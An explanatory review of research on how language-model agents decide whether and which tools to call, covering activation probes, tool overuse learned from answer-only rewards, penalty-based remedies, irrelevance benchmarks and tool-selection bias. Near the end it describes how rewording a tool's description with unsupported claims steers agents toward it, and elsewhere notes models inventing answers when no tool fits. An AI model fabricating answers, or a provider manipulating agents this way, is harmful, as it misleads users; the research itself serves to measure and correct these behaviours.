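In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what leads a model to call a tool, if not the need for one. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which begins every tool call with the same special token. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs where the first version led to a tool call and the second didn't.

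The average difference between the two sets of activations at layer 24 was a direction that controlled whether the model called the tool. In a separate test set, adding it to the activations made the model call the tool on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" requests. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where subtracting the direction stopped 37% of calls and adding it caused a call in 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text.

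Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Most of the tendency to call a tool came from the instructions on how to format a tool call. Without them, the model hardly ever made a call. When they were the only part of the standard instructions left, it almost always did, whichever kind of verb the request contained. Verbs such as "discuss" reduced the tendency less when the researchers removed the description of the tool. Replacing the description with other text of the same length restored part of that reduction.

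On this account, the model starts out inclined to call a tool, and the wording of the request can keep it from doing so. Neither the inclination nor the wording indicates whether the model could solve the problem alone, which may be why its calls don't always match its need for a tool. But the experiment didn't vary the difficulty of the tasks, and discussing code is arguably a different task from writing it. The initial inclination could also come from training.

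Some evidence suggests that reasoning comes too late to change the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a reasoning model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. Changing the model's activations reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

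Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found a different pattern for one type of error, calling a tool when no available tool could help. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before acting, a detector that used activations from the end of the prompt predicted these errors poorly, with an average precision of 0.08, where 1 is perfect. With activations from the end of the reasoning, it reached 0.68. The decision to call a tool in these cases seems to form while the model reasons, so a detector that uses only activations from the prompt would miss it.

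Ke and colleagues also used their detectors to intervene, changing a model's activations only when a detector predicted a mistake. Pushing the model away from tools on every request suppressed legitimate calls too, much as the instruction to use tools sparingly did. Across six models, the selective method lowered the rate of calls made when no suitable tool was available from 13.1% to 2.6%, and raised the rate of correct calls when one was required from 68.9% to 83.1%.

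### Whether models "already know"

Sun and colleagues' experiments support the claim that someone with access to a model's activations and several hundred labelled examples can predict when the model will fail without tools. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, that agents "already know" when to call tools. The model never received those labels. Researchers who study probes have long distinguished between information that a classifier can extract and information that a model uses. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a probe can extract a property accurately even when the model doesn't need it for its task.

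Ke and colleagues found that randomly chosen sets of neurons detected tool errors almost as well as carefully selected ones, and that changing the neurons their probe relied on most affected behaviour no more than changing others did. Cheng and colleagues could control tool calls by changing activations along the action direction, but they describe their evidence about need as only correlational.

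A probe might also detect something simpler than the limits of a model's ability. In arithmetic, longer numbers are usually harder, and a classifier could learn this without any information about the particular model. Sun and colleagues offer several replies:

- **Results within each difficulty level.** The probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.96 when the test included only easy, only medium or only hard tasks. They could have recognised the type of task, however, since some environments are harder than others at the same level.
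- **A probe trained on difficulty.** For Qwen3-4B, the researchers trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones. With about the same number of calls, it led to 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on need. The second probe had fewer training examples, which may explain part of the gap.
- **New environments.** Probes trained on three of the five single-problem environments for one kind of need worked about as well across all five.
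- **New questions.** Without retraining, the When2Tool probe scored between 0.67 and 0.80 on the six sets of search questions. This is well above chance but below its scores on the original test.

Sun and colleagues accept that these tests don't rule out surface cues. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text is a more direct check. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem, which is close to predicting whether it needs a tool. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for one based on length. On programming problems, the probes' advantage was often small, and for one model the word-frequency classifier did slightly better.

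The same study compared the models' difficulties with those of students who had taken the same mathematics competition. The probes predicted a model's failures better than the students' results did, which is good evidence that activations contain information about the particular model. But this information became harder to extract as the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's score fell from 0.78 with little reasoning to 0.64 with a lot, while the model's accuracy rose. A model's activations before it reasons may not show which problems it can solve after long reasoning.

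Factual questions give fewer surface cues than arithmetic, and Cheng and colleagues found need harder to detect on them. The same was true of a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, whose need probe scored above 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and 40% on factual questions. Surface cues may therefore explain part of the arithmetic result. They can't easily explain all of the factual result, because Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found in *No Answer Needed* that probes trained on trivia also predicted correct answers on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

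The ten-out-of-ten rule also affects the size of the gap. When Cheng and colleagues required five correct answers in a row, 26% of arithmetic problems on average counted as needing the tool. Requiring 15 raised this to 35% for the same models. Some of the missed calls are therefore on problems that a model would usually solve. But the rule can't explain Qwen3-8B's needless calculator calls, since a looser rule would count even more of its calls as unnecessary.

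All these probes require access to a model's activations, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly small or mid-sized ones. For commercial models, outside researchers can only compare a model's statements with its actions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 18 models in *From Knowing to Acting*. In one run, they asked each model which tools a task required without letting it carry out the task. In a separate run, they let it act freely. The table covers 398 tasks, such as translation and summarising, that the researchers classified as needing no tool.

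| Model | Said no tool was needed | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% |

GPT-5 usually recognised that it needed no tool but still used one on about four tasks in ten. GPT-4o, by contrast, managed without tools more often than it said it could. The labels are the same for every model, so some of the calls may have helped a model that was weak at a task. Even so, the gap between judgement and action isn't confined to small models, and its direction varies by model.

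## How training teaches models to call tools they do not need

If a model calls tools whether or not it needs them, it may have learned to do so in training. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using mathematics problems and a single tool, a Python interpreter.

### Call rates and ability

To estimate how reliably a model solves each problem alone, the researchers had it answer 1,024 times without the interpreter and calculated the share of right answers. With so many attempts, chance typically shifts that share by less than two percentage points. The model then made eight more attempts at each problem with the interpreter available. The problems were the 1,319 test questions from GSM8K and 60 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder school competition.

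Models did not reliably call the tool when they needed it. Calls became only slightly rarer as unaided success rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved without the tool more than 90% of the time. (Another table in the paper lists 0.56 calls for it on easy GSM8K questions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they solved without the tool less than 20% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the tool helped most where unaided success was between 20% and 40%, and lowered accuracy where unaided success was above about 80%.

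Zeng and colleagues conclude that models underestimate their own knowledge, a tendency they call a "knowledge epistemic illusion". But the experiment measured only tool calls, and a model that calls tools out of habit would produce the same flat pattern. GPT-5 also made needless calls on tasks it had said required no tool, which suggests habit.

### Easy and hard questions on GSM8K

In a second test, Zeng and colleagues had models answer every GSM8K question eight times without the tool and eight times with it. They classed a question as simple for a model if at least half of its unaided answers were right, and as complex otherwise. With the tool, the average accuracy of six leading commercial and open models fell from 93.20% to 86.40% on simple questions and rose from 16.42% to 45.97% on complex ones. The models called the tool about equally often on both types, averaging 0.53 calls per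 simple question and 0.58 per complex one.

The same eight unaided runs were used to sort the questions and to set the baseline, which exaggerates both effects. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, the questions it happens to get right in at least four of the eight runs count as simple, and its average on them is 61%. The rest count as complex, and its average on them is 31%. In eight new runs, it would average 50% on both groups. Even a tool with no effect would therefore seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on simple questions and raise it by 19 on complex ones.

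Combining the two groups removes this bias, because questions are then no longer selected by their results. The last column below shows the combined change, using the group sizes in the paper's appendix. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Simple questions | Change on simple | Change on complex | Change on all 1,319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 | −4.3 | +5.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,123 | −11.5 | +51.0 | −2.2 |
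| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 | +1.9 | +45.2 | +33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,276 | −5.1 | +11.1 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,137 | −16.8 | +35.9 | −9.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,205 | −5.0 | +28.4 | −2.1 |

Five of the six models still did worse with the tool, so the bias doesn't fully explain the harm. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose unaided accuracy works out to a suspiciously low 36%. Llama 3.2 3B, a far weaker model, reached 77% in the same study, so the test may have failed to parse many of Claude's answers.

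Needless calls can't easily account for all of the losses either. GPT-5.2 made about one call per ten questions and lost 3.8 points. For calls alone to explain that loss, more than a third of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Paturi and colleagues had already found that having a tool available can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't call it.

### Where the accuracy goes

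Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated the possible causes by adding the parts of a tool system one at a time. The model first reasoned in prose. It then got a prompt in the format used for tool calls, but no tool. Next it could call a tool that returned only a placeholder, and finally it got the working tool. If $A$ is accuracy, the total change splits into three parts:

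$$A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{prose}} = (A_{\text{format}} - A_{\text{prose}}) + (A_{\text{dummy}} - A_{\text{format}}) + (A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{dummy}}).$$

The models had a calculator for GSM8K, and tools for searching and reading the supplied text for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Most versions of each question included extra sentences that were related but unhelpful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

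| Task and model | Prose | Format only | Dummy tool | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | 84.8 | 30.6 | 52.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | 78.6 | 50.9 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7 | 86.8 | 48.8 | 76.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.8 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 72.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |

The format alone lowered Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score by almost 13 points and Qwen3-4B's by less than one. The largest drop came with the dummy tool, and the working calculator recovered only part of it. On the original questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% in prose and 75.4% with the calculator, so the added sentences were not the main cause of the drop.

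The dummy-tool step probably overstates the harm done by making calls. The prompt told models to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to calculate in their heads, so a model that obeyed could not do the sum. This inflates the loss at that step and the recovery at the next. The overall gap doesn't depend on the dummy tool, but it does reflect a difference in prompts. The prose prompt called for step-by-step working before the answer, and the calculator prompt for a brief explanation after it.

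The models' mistakes suggest that losing the written working hurt their accuracy. The models averaged between 1 and 1.5 calculator calls per question, although these problems take several steps. In 58% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 70% of Qwen3-32B's, the model had made too few successful calls to complete the calculation. GPT-4.1-mini also had trouble using the calculator's result, getting 18% of the questions wrong even when the researchers rigged the calculator to return the correct final answer.

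The calculator also added little. Of the GSM8K questions that models answered correctly with the working calculator but incorrectly with the dummy, they had already solved 90% to 95% in prose.

Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy that adds tool calls instead of removing them. Before the model submits an answer, a small classifier can send it back to the calculator. On held-out GSM8K questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when the model also had to review its work in words first. The same model scored 82.6% when it answered in plain prose. The other models gained much less from the remedy.

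### What a reward for the final answer teaches

Many tool-using models learn by reinforcement learning from a reward that depends only on the final answer, and R1-Code-Interpreter's came close to this. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question by turning the reward $r_i$ for each into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

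where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes two attempts and both are right, one with no calls and the other with three. Both receive a reward of 1, which is also the mean, so both advantages are 0 and training does not discourage the three calls. If the attempt without calls had been wrong, the rewards would have been 0 and 1 and the advantages −1 and +1. Training would then have reinforced all three calls, even if only one of them had helped.

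Zeng and colleagues express the same point as a condition. If $\Delta P$ is the increase in the chance of a right answer, $\Delta C$ the extra cost of the tool, $R$ the reward for a right answer and $\lambda$ the weight on cost, calling is the best choice when

$$\Delta P > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C.$$

An answer-only reward sets $\lambda$ to zero, so any improvement in the answer justifies a call. The reward still discourages calls that make answers worse, but it neither encourages nor discourages calls that change nothing.

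Needless calls may become more common because a model learns to call a tool where it helps and carries the habit over to other questions. Indifference to needless calls wouldn't explain the increase by itself. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by training a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which don't. In one version, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. After training, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K mathematics problems when they carried the tag and 0.9% when they didn't. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a reward based on the answer would hardly have penalized the needless searches.

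Adding tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems produced no comparable habit. The model's factual accuracy had improved greatly during training but its mathematics had not, which fits the idea that models form habits around tools whose use has been rewarded. Because the tags were artificial, the experiment shows that training can create such habits, but not how often ordinary training does.

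### How calls change during training

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use Python, rewarding them only for correct answers, and tracked their calls on AIME problems. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of calls per problem to 6.8. The trained models also made more calls than the researchers considered a reasonable upper bound, which was the largest number of calls in any correct answer to each problem before reinforcement learning, averaged across problems.

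Some of this growth was useful. The 7-billion-parameter model could solve few AIME problems alone, and after training its accuracy with the tool on the 2024 problems was 40%, compared with 10% for the original model. A limit based on what a model could solve before reinforcement learning may be too low for the problems it learned to solve afterwards. On GSM8K, which is a better test of needless calls, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls rose from 1.5 to 2.2 per question, but the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 1.0 to 0.5.

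On simple GSM8K questions, models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 calls, 65% more than the 0.86 averaged by ordinary open models. The paper's introduction describes this as an increase as training proceeds, but the figure compares different models.

Other studies have found that tool use can rise or fall during training. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) also reports a steady rise in calls. But in *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which trained models to use image-analysis tools, calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that tool use on visual tasks fell almost to zero under standard training while accuracy improved. Adding a bonus for successful tool use raised the share of attempts with a call from about 20% to 100% but improved accuracy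 only marginally. Models rewarded only for their answers can therefore learn to overuse tools, but they do not always do so.

### Preferring the leaner solution

The first remedy that Zeng and colleagues tried was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. They used questions from GSM8K's training set and paired right answers that took zero or one call with right answers that took many. For a lean answer $y_w$ and a wasteful one $y_l$, training minimises

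$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to an answer, $\sigma$ here is the function that converts a number to a probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the lean answer becomes more likely relative to the wasteful one.

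On the combined GSM8K and AIME problems, this cut tool calls by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, and by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. GSM8K supplies 96% of those problems, so the averages mostly reflect easy questions. On GSM8K, ReTool-32B's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5, while its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. On the harder 2025 AIME problems, its calls fell only from 3.1 to 2.5, as they should if the model is choosing well when to use tools.

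The pairs include no case where calling a tool is better, so training on them does not directly discourage underuse. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME problems and rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 ones. With only 30 problems in each set, either change could be noise.

### Charging for calls

The second remedy changes the reward. For an attempt with $c$ calls, it is

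$$r = \begin{cases}1 - 0.05\,\min(c,16) & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A right answer earns a reward of at least 0.2 however many calls the model makes, and a wrong one earns −1 even with no calls. The model therefore can't gain much by giving up accuracy to save calls. If it answers correctly 80% of the time without calls, making a single call increases its expected reward as long as accuracy rises to just over 82%.

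In the two-attempt example, the rewards become 1 and 0.85, so training now favours the answer without calls. If a third attempt is wrong, the advantages are about +0.79 for the right answer without calls, +0.62 for the right answer with three calls and −1.41 for the wrong answer. Training then makes both right answers more likely, but favours the one without calls slightly more.

A penalty on tool calls can still cause underuse if the model stops trying the tool before learning what it is good for. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that this can happen when strong penalties apply early in training. Zeng and colleagues started from models that had already learned to use Python, and sampled 32 attempts per question to improve the chance of finding a right answer with few calls.

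Compared with answer-only training, the new reward cut the average number of calls across GSM8K and the two AIME sets by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for the 32-billion one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by about 0.6 for the larger. The size of the saving is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for the smaller model. The main results list 1.7 calls per question, but a comparison of training settings lists 4.72 with 32 attempts, hardly fewer than the 5.11 under the answer-only reward.

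Yang and colleagues used a stricter penalty, subtracting 0.5 for every call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary, whether or not the answer was right. This removed the searches triggered by the tag, and accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems rose to 92.8%. But a right answer with three such calls scores −0.5, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer with none, so the method relies heavily on GPT-5 Nano's judgement.

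Even a small penalty for tool calls can have a large effect after GRPO rescales the rewards. If two right answers earn 1 and 0.85, their advantages become +1 and −1, so the second is discouraged as strongly as if it had been wrong. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) calculates separate advantages for correctness and for calls, then limits the second so that it can't outweigh the first. When every attempt is right, only a small pressure against calls remains. The method also penalizes calls only in right answers, and only on questions where more than 20% of the model's attempts succeed.

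With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's calls on GSM8K fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per question, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME problems, calls fell less, from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. The training also reduced the model's need for the tool. When neither model could use tools, it scored up to 4.8 points higher on those problems than the answer-only version.

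It is also hard to decide how many calls a question should take. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that compares the number of calls used for each right answer with the fewest used for any right answer to the same question. It cut calls by up to 68.3% with similar accuracy. But that minimum comes from the model's own attempts, so one lucky guess without tools can set the target at zero. When Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with their own version of this reward in *CARE-PO*, the model's calls eventually collapsed to 0.01 per attempt, although those of two smaller models did not collapse.

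Ye and colleagues instead fix a budget for each question before training. A judge model takes a successful solution, removes the unnecessary steps and counts the calls that remain. The reward is

$$r = V\big[1 + 0.5\tanh(\gamma(1-u))\big], \qquad u = \frac{c}{B} + (1-E),$$

where $B$ is the budget, $E$ is the share of the required evidence that the model found, and $c$ counts repeated calls twice. $V$ is 1 for a right answer and less than a third for a wrong one, which keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one. The setting $\gamma$ controls the price of a call.

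Suppose the budget is four calls, $\gamma$ is 1 and the model finds all the evidence. A correct answer then earns 1.23 with two calls, 1 with four and 0.62 with eight. A lucky guess with no calls and no evidence also has $u = 1$ and earns 1, so the model gets no bonus for skipping the research.

On GAIA, a test of multi-step research tasks, training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 51.3% to 57.4% and cut its tool calls from 10.7 to 5.2 per question. For the 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those attempts had ended in wrong answers. But 21% of the calls that training removed were necessary, according to the judge model. On simpler questions, most of which required only two facts, the 9-billion-parameter model called tools about a quarter as often as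 before, and its accuracy on one set of these questions fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

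## Choosing among many tools, or none of them

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one tool and measured whether it used the tool when it should. Agents in real products may have dozens of tools, and sometimes several of them, or none, can do what the user wants.

### When no tool fits

The standard test of the first situation is irrelevance detection, part of the benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Each item pairs a request with functions that cannot help with it. A model passes if it writes no function call, whether it explains that the functions are unsuitable or just replies in ordinary text. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 1,124 such items in the current version. They make up 10% of the overall score, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*.

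On this test, Zeng and colleagues report average scores of 80.2% for leading models and 62.5% for open ones, so the leading models called a useless tool on about one request in five. Zeng and colleagues blame weak reasoning but did not test that explanation.

A model that never calls a tool would score 100% on irrelevance tests, where no available tool fits the request, so that score means little without one for requests that do need a call. In Ross and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 1B beat Llama 3.1 70B on irrelevance, by 52.9% to 36.5%. But it made the right call on only 13.2% of ordinary requests, compared with 68.3% for the larger model.

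Some other recent scores are higher, though they come from different models and parts of the benchmark and don't show a trend. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), an agent scored 84.9% alone and 89.6% when a second model reviewed its proposed calls. With o3-mini as the reviewer, it scored 91.0%. The first reviewer added less than half a point on requests that needed a call, and it sometimes rejected valid calls as incomplete.

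Training can also lower the score. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model scored 75.0% after fine-tuning for tool use, about 15 points lower than before. In the training data, every request on the same topic as a tool led to a call. Adding examples of related but unsuitable tools restored the score to 89.6%, but the model became worse at asking for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

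*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents an open model family, took a simpler approach and added tool definitions to training conversations that called no tool. The 8-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its predecessor's irrelevance score. Ross and colleagues had tried something similar with a 4-billion-parameter model, which then called tools too rarely.

An irrelevance test is also easier when its tools have little to do with the request, which Ross and colleagues note is often the case in BFCL. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 5,050 harder cases, where the tool is wrong but the request supplies a value for each of its arguments. In one, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The only tool checks Nintendo Switch games, but it takes a title and a region, and the request contains both.

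Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters called a randomly chosen tool on less than 0.2% of requests. On the harder cases, they called the wrong tool 10.5% to 41.9% of the time, depending on the model. Giving the tool more arguments that matched the request raised the rate to as much as 90.4%. When the researchers replaced one argument with something the request didn't mention, Qwen3-8B's wrong calls fell by 58%, although the tool was just as useless as before. When deciding whether to call a tool, these models seem to rely heavily on whether they can fill in its arguments. But the Qwen models ran without extended reasoning, and none of the five was a leading commercial model.

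### Four ways to respond

A model that cannot look up a student's grades could invent them and still pass BFCL's test, because the test only checks that the model doesn't call a tool. When2Call, a benchmark by Ross and colleagues, therefore separates four behaviours: calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying that the request cannot be met, and answering anyway, which is always wrong on this benchmark.

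In one of the paper's examples, a model with access only to student records receives a question about grades. The version below uses invented details to show how the researchers get three test items from one tool. Suppose the tool requires a student number and a year, and returns the student's enrolment record.

| Request | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Show the 2024 enrolment record for student 4417. | Call the tool |
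| Show the enrolment record for student 4417. | Ask which year |
| What grade did student 4417 get in chemistry in 2024? | Say that the request cannot be met |

The first request comes from BFCL. Mixtral 8x22B, a language model, writes the other two requests and the wrong responses. For the question about grades, the wrong responses are a made-up grade, a call to the enrolment tool and a needless question back to the user.

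For open models, the researchers calculate how likely the model is to write each of the four responses, and count the likeliest as its choice. Longer responses tend to be less likely simply because they contain more tokens, so one version of the score corrects for length:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \frac{\log P(a \mid x)}{L(a)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability of response $a$, and $L(a)$ is its length in bytes. Suppose a 40-byte tool call has a log-probability of −20, and a 120-byte admission that the model can't help has a log-probability of −48. Without the correction, the tool call scores higher and is the model's choice. Dividing by length gives −0.5 per byte for the call and −0.4 for the admission, so the choice changes to the admission.

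This method doesn't work for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. For those, GPT-4 Turbo sorts free-form replies to 300 of the questions into the four categories. It only has to identify the kind of reply, which is easier than judging whether the model picked the best tool.

The next table gives the percentage of right choices for each kind of request, calculated from the published counts.

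| Model | Should call | Should ask | Should say it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86 | 64 | 4 |
| xLAM 7B | 58 | 60 | 13 |

Llama called a tool on almost every question. It was right on 38% of all questions, just above the 35% it would have scored by always calling. When its tools could not meet a request, Qwen made no call 63% of the time, and a test that checked only for calls would have counted those responses as correct. But it said that it couldn't help in only 4% of cases. More often, it made up an answer or asked for information that would not have helped. xLAM, a model built for tool use, often asked for details that the request already contained.

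The two benchmarks can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4o scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance test and GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.6%, but on When2Call GPT-4 Turbo scored higher, 64.3% to 61.3%. GPT-4 Turbo also sorted the replies, including its own, but the gap on the irrelevance test is too large for that to explain the difference.

Newer small models still call tools too often. *Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for all 3,652 When2Call questions. A tool call is correct on 1,295 of them. Qwen3.5-9B made a call on 2,151 questions and Gemma 3 4B on 3,037, so at least 856 and 1,742 of those calls, respectively, were wrong. Qwen3.5-9B said it couldn't help on 486 questions, although this was the right response to another 1,295.

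Some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Ross and colleagues inspected 50 of the requests that no tool was supposed to meet and found problems with nine. Three of the nine could be answered at least partly without a tool.

### Training on the four behaviours

Ross and colleagues also tested whether training could improve these choices, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The baseline learned from existing collections of tool-use examples. A second version also learned from correct responses in a separate When2Call training set. A third started from the baseline and had preference training on pairs of right and wrong responses. Half the pairs contrasted two behaviours, such as saying that a request can't be met versus inventing an answer. The other half contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, to keep the model from getting worse at calling tools.

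The table shows the results for the larger model. The first three columns come from the published When2Call counts, and the last two are BFCL scores. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Should call | Should ask | Should say it can't | BFCL ordinary calls | BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97 | 27 | 17 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| Imitation | 88 | 71 | 40 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| Preference | 77 | 64 | 66 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

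Ross and colleagues conclude that preference training strikes a good balance, because the model became much better at declining while its score on ordinary BFCL calls barely changed. On When2Call, however, correct calls fell from 97% to 77%, and the model declined 138 of the 1,295 requests that its tools could handle. The smaller model's score on ordinary BFCL calls also fell, from 57.9% to 54.0%.

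About 65% of When2Call's questions should not lead to a tool call, probably a much larger share than in most products. If all errors matter equally and the model performs as it did on the test, preference training improves overall accuracy only when at least about a third of requests should not lead to a call. It would be worthwhile at a lower share if a wrong call could do real damage, for example by transferring money.

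### Several tools that would do

When several tools can handle a request, ordinary accuracy tests count any of them as correct, so the tests don't show whether a model favours one. A preference still matters if the tools differ in price, speed or reliability, or if providers earn money from each call.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took BFCL requests with one suitable tool and added a copy of that tool. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly on 80.2% of requests and the second on 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. To cancel out the effect of order, the researchers ran their later comparisons with the tools in both orders.

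In one experiment, researchers gave models two copies of the same tool and reworded the description of one, leaving its function unchanged. With the most effective combination of changes, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B each used the reworded tool more than ten times as often as the original. Unsupported claims about a tool's merits had a much larger effect than usage examples, even though examples help a model use the tool. Across ten models, the most effective single kind of change led to correct use of the reworded tool on 81.8% of requests and of the original on 7.3%.

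The models made a correct call about as often as before, so an accuracy score would hardly have changed. A provider could exploit the effect of wording to attract calls to an inferior tool. But the experiment used exact copies, so it doesn't show how far wording can outweigh a visible difference in what the tools do.

Real services are rarely exact copies of each other. For *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five services from an online marketplace. The services in each group did the same job, such as weather forecasting, and each group had 100 requests that any of its services should be able to handle. They ran each request five times and rotated the list of services between runs, so that every service appeared once in every position.

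They measured how far a model's choices were from an even split. If $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to service $i$ out of $K$ services, the bias towards particular services is

$$\delta_{\mathrm{API}} = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac1K\right|.$$

This is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. Position bias, $\delta_{\mathrm{pos}}$, is calculated the same way for positions in the list, and the combined score is the average of the two.

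Suppose a model makes 100 choices, and the five services receive 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 of them. An even split would be 20 each, so the differences are 30, 0, 10, 10 and 10. Half their total is 30, which makes $\delta_{\mathrm{API}}$ 0.30. If the five list positions receive 36, 16, 16, 16 and 16 of the same 100 choices, the differences are 16, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and $\delta_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is 0.16. The combined score is 0.23.

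| Model | Service bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Six of the seven models had combined scores between 0.33 and 0.38, which is worse than it looks, because a model that always chose the same service would score only 0.4. Such a model would have a service bias of 0.8 but a position bias of 0, since that service appears in every position equally often. A model that always chose the first tool in the list would also score 0.4.

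Most of the models tended to favour the same services, so a provider that one model rarely chooses may rarely be chosen by the others too. Blankenstein and colleagues identified the match between a request and a tool's description as the strongest factor in these choices, but the evidence is limited. The correlation between that match and how often a model chose the service was 0.41 for a Qwen3 model, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Together, the seven features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation for any model.

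Training a model on text about a service can also make the model choose it more often. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens that repeatedly mentioned one service. That service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below an even share of 20%.

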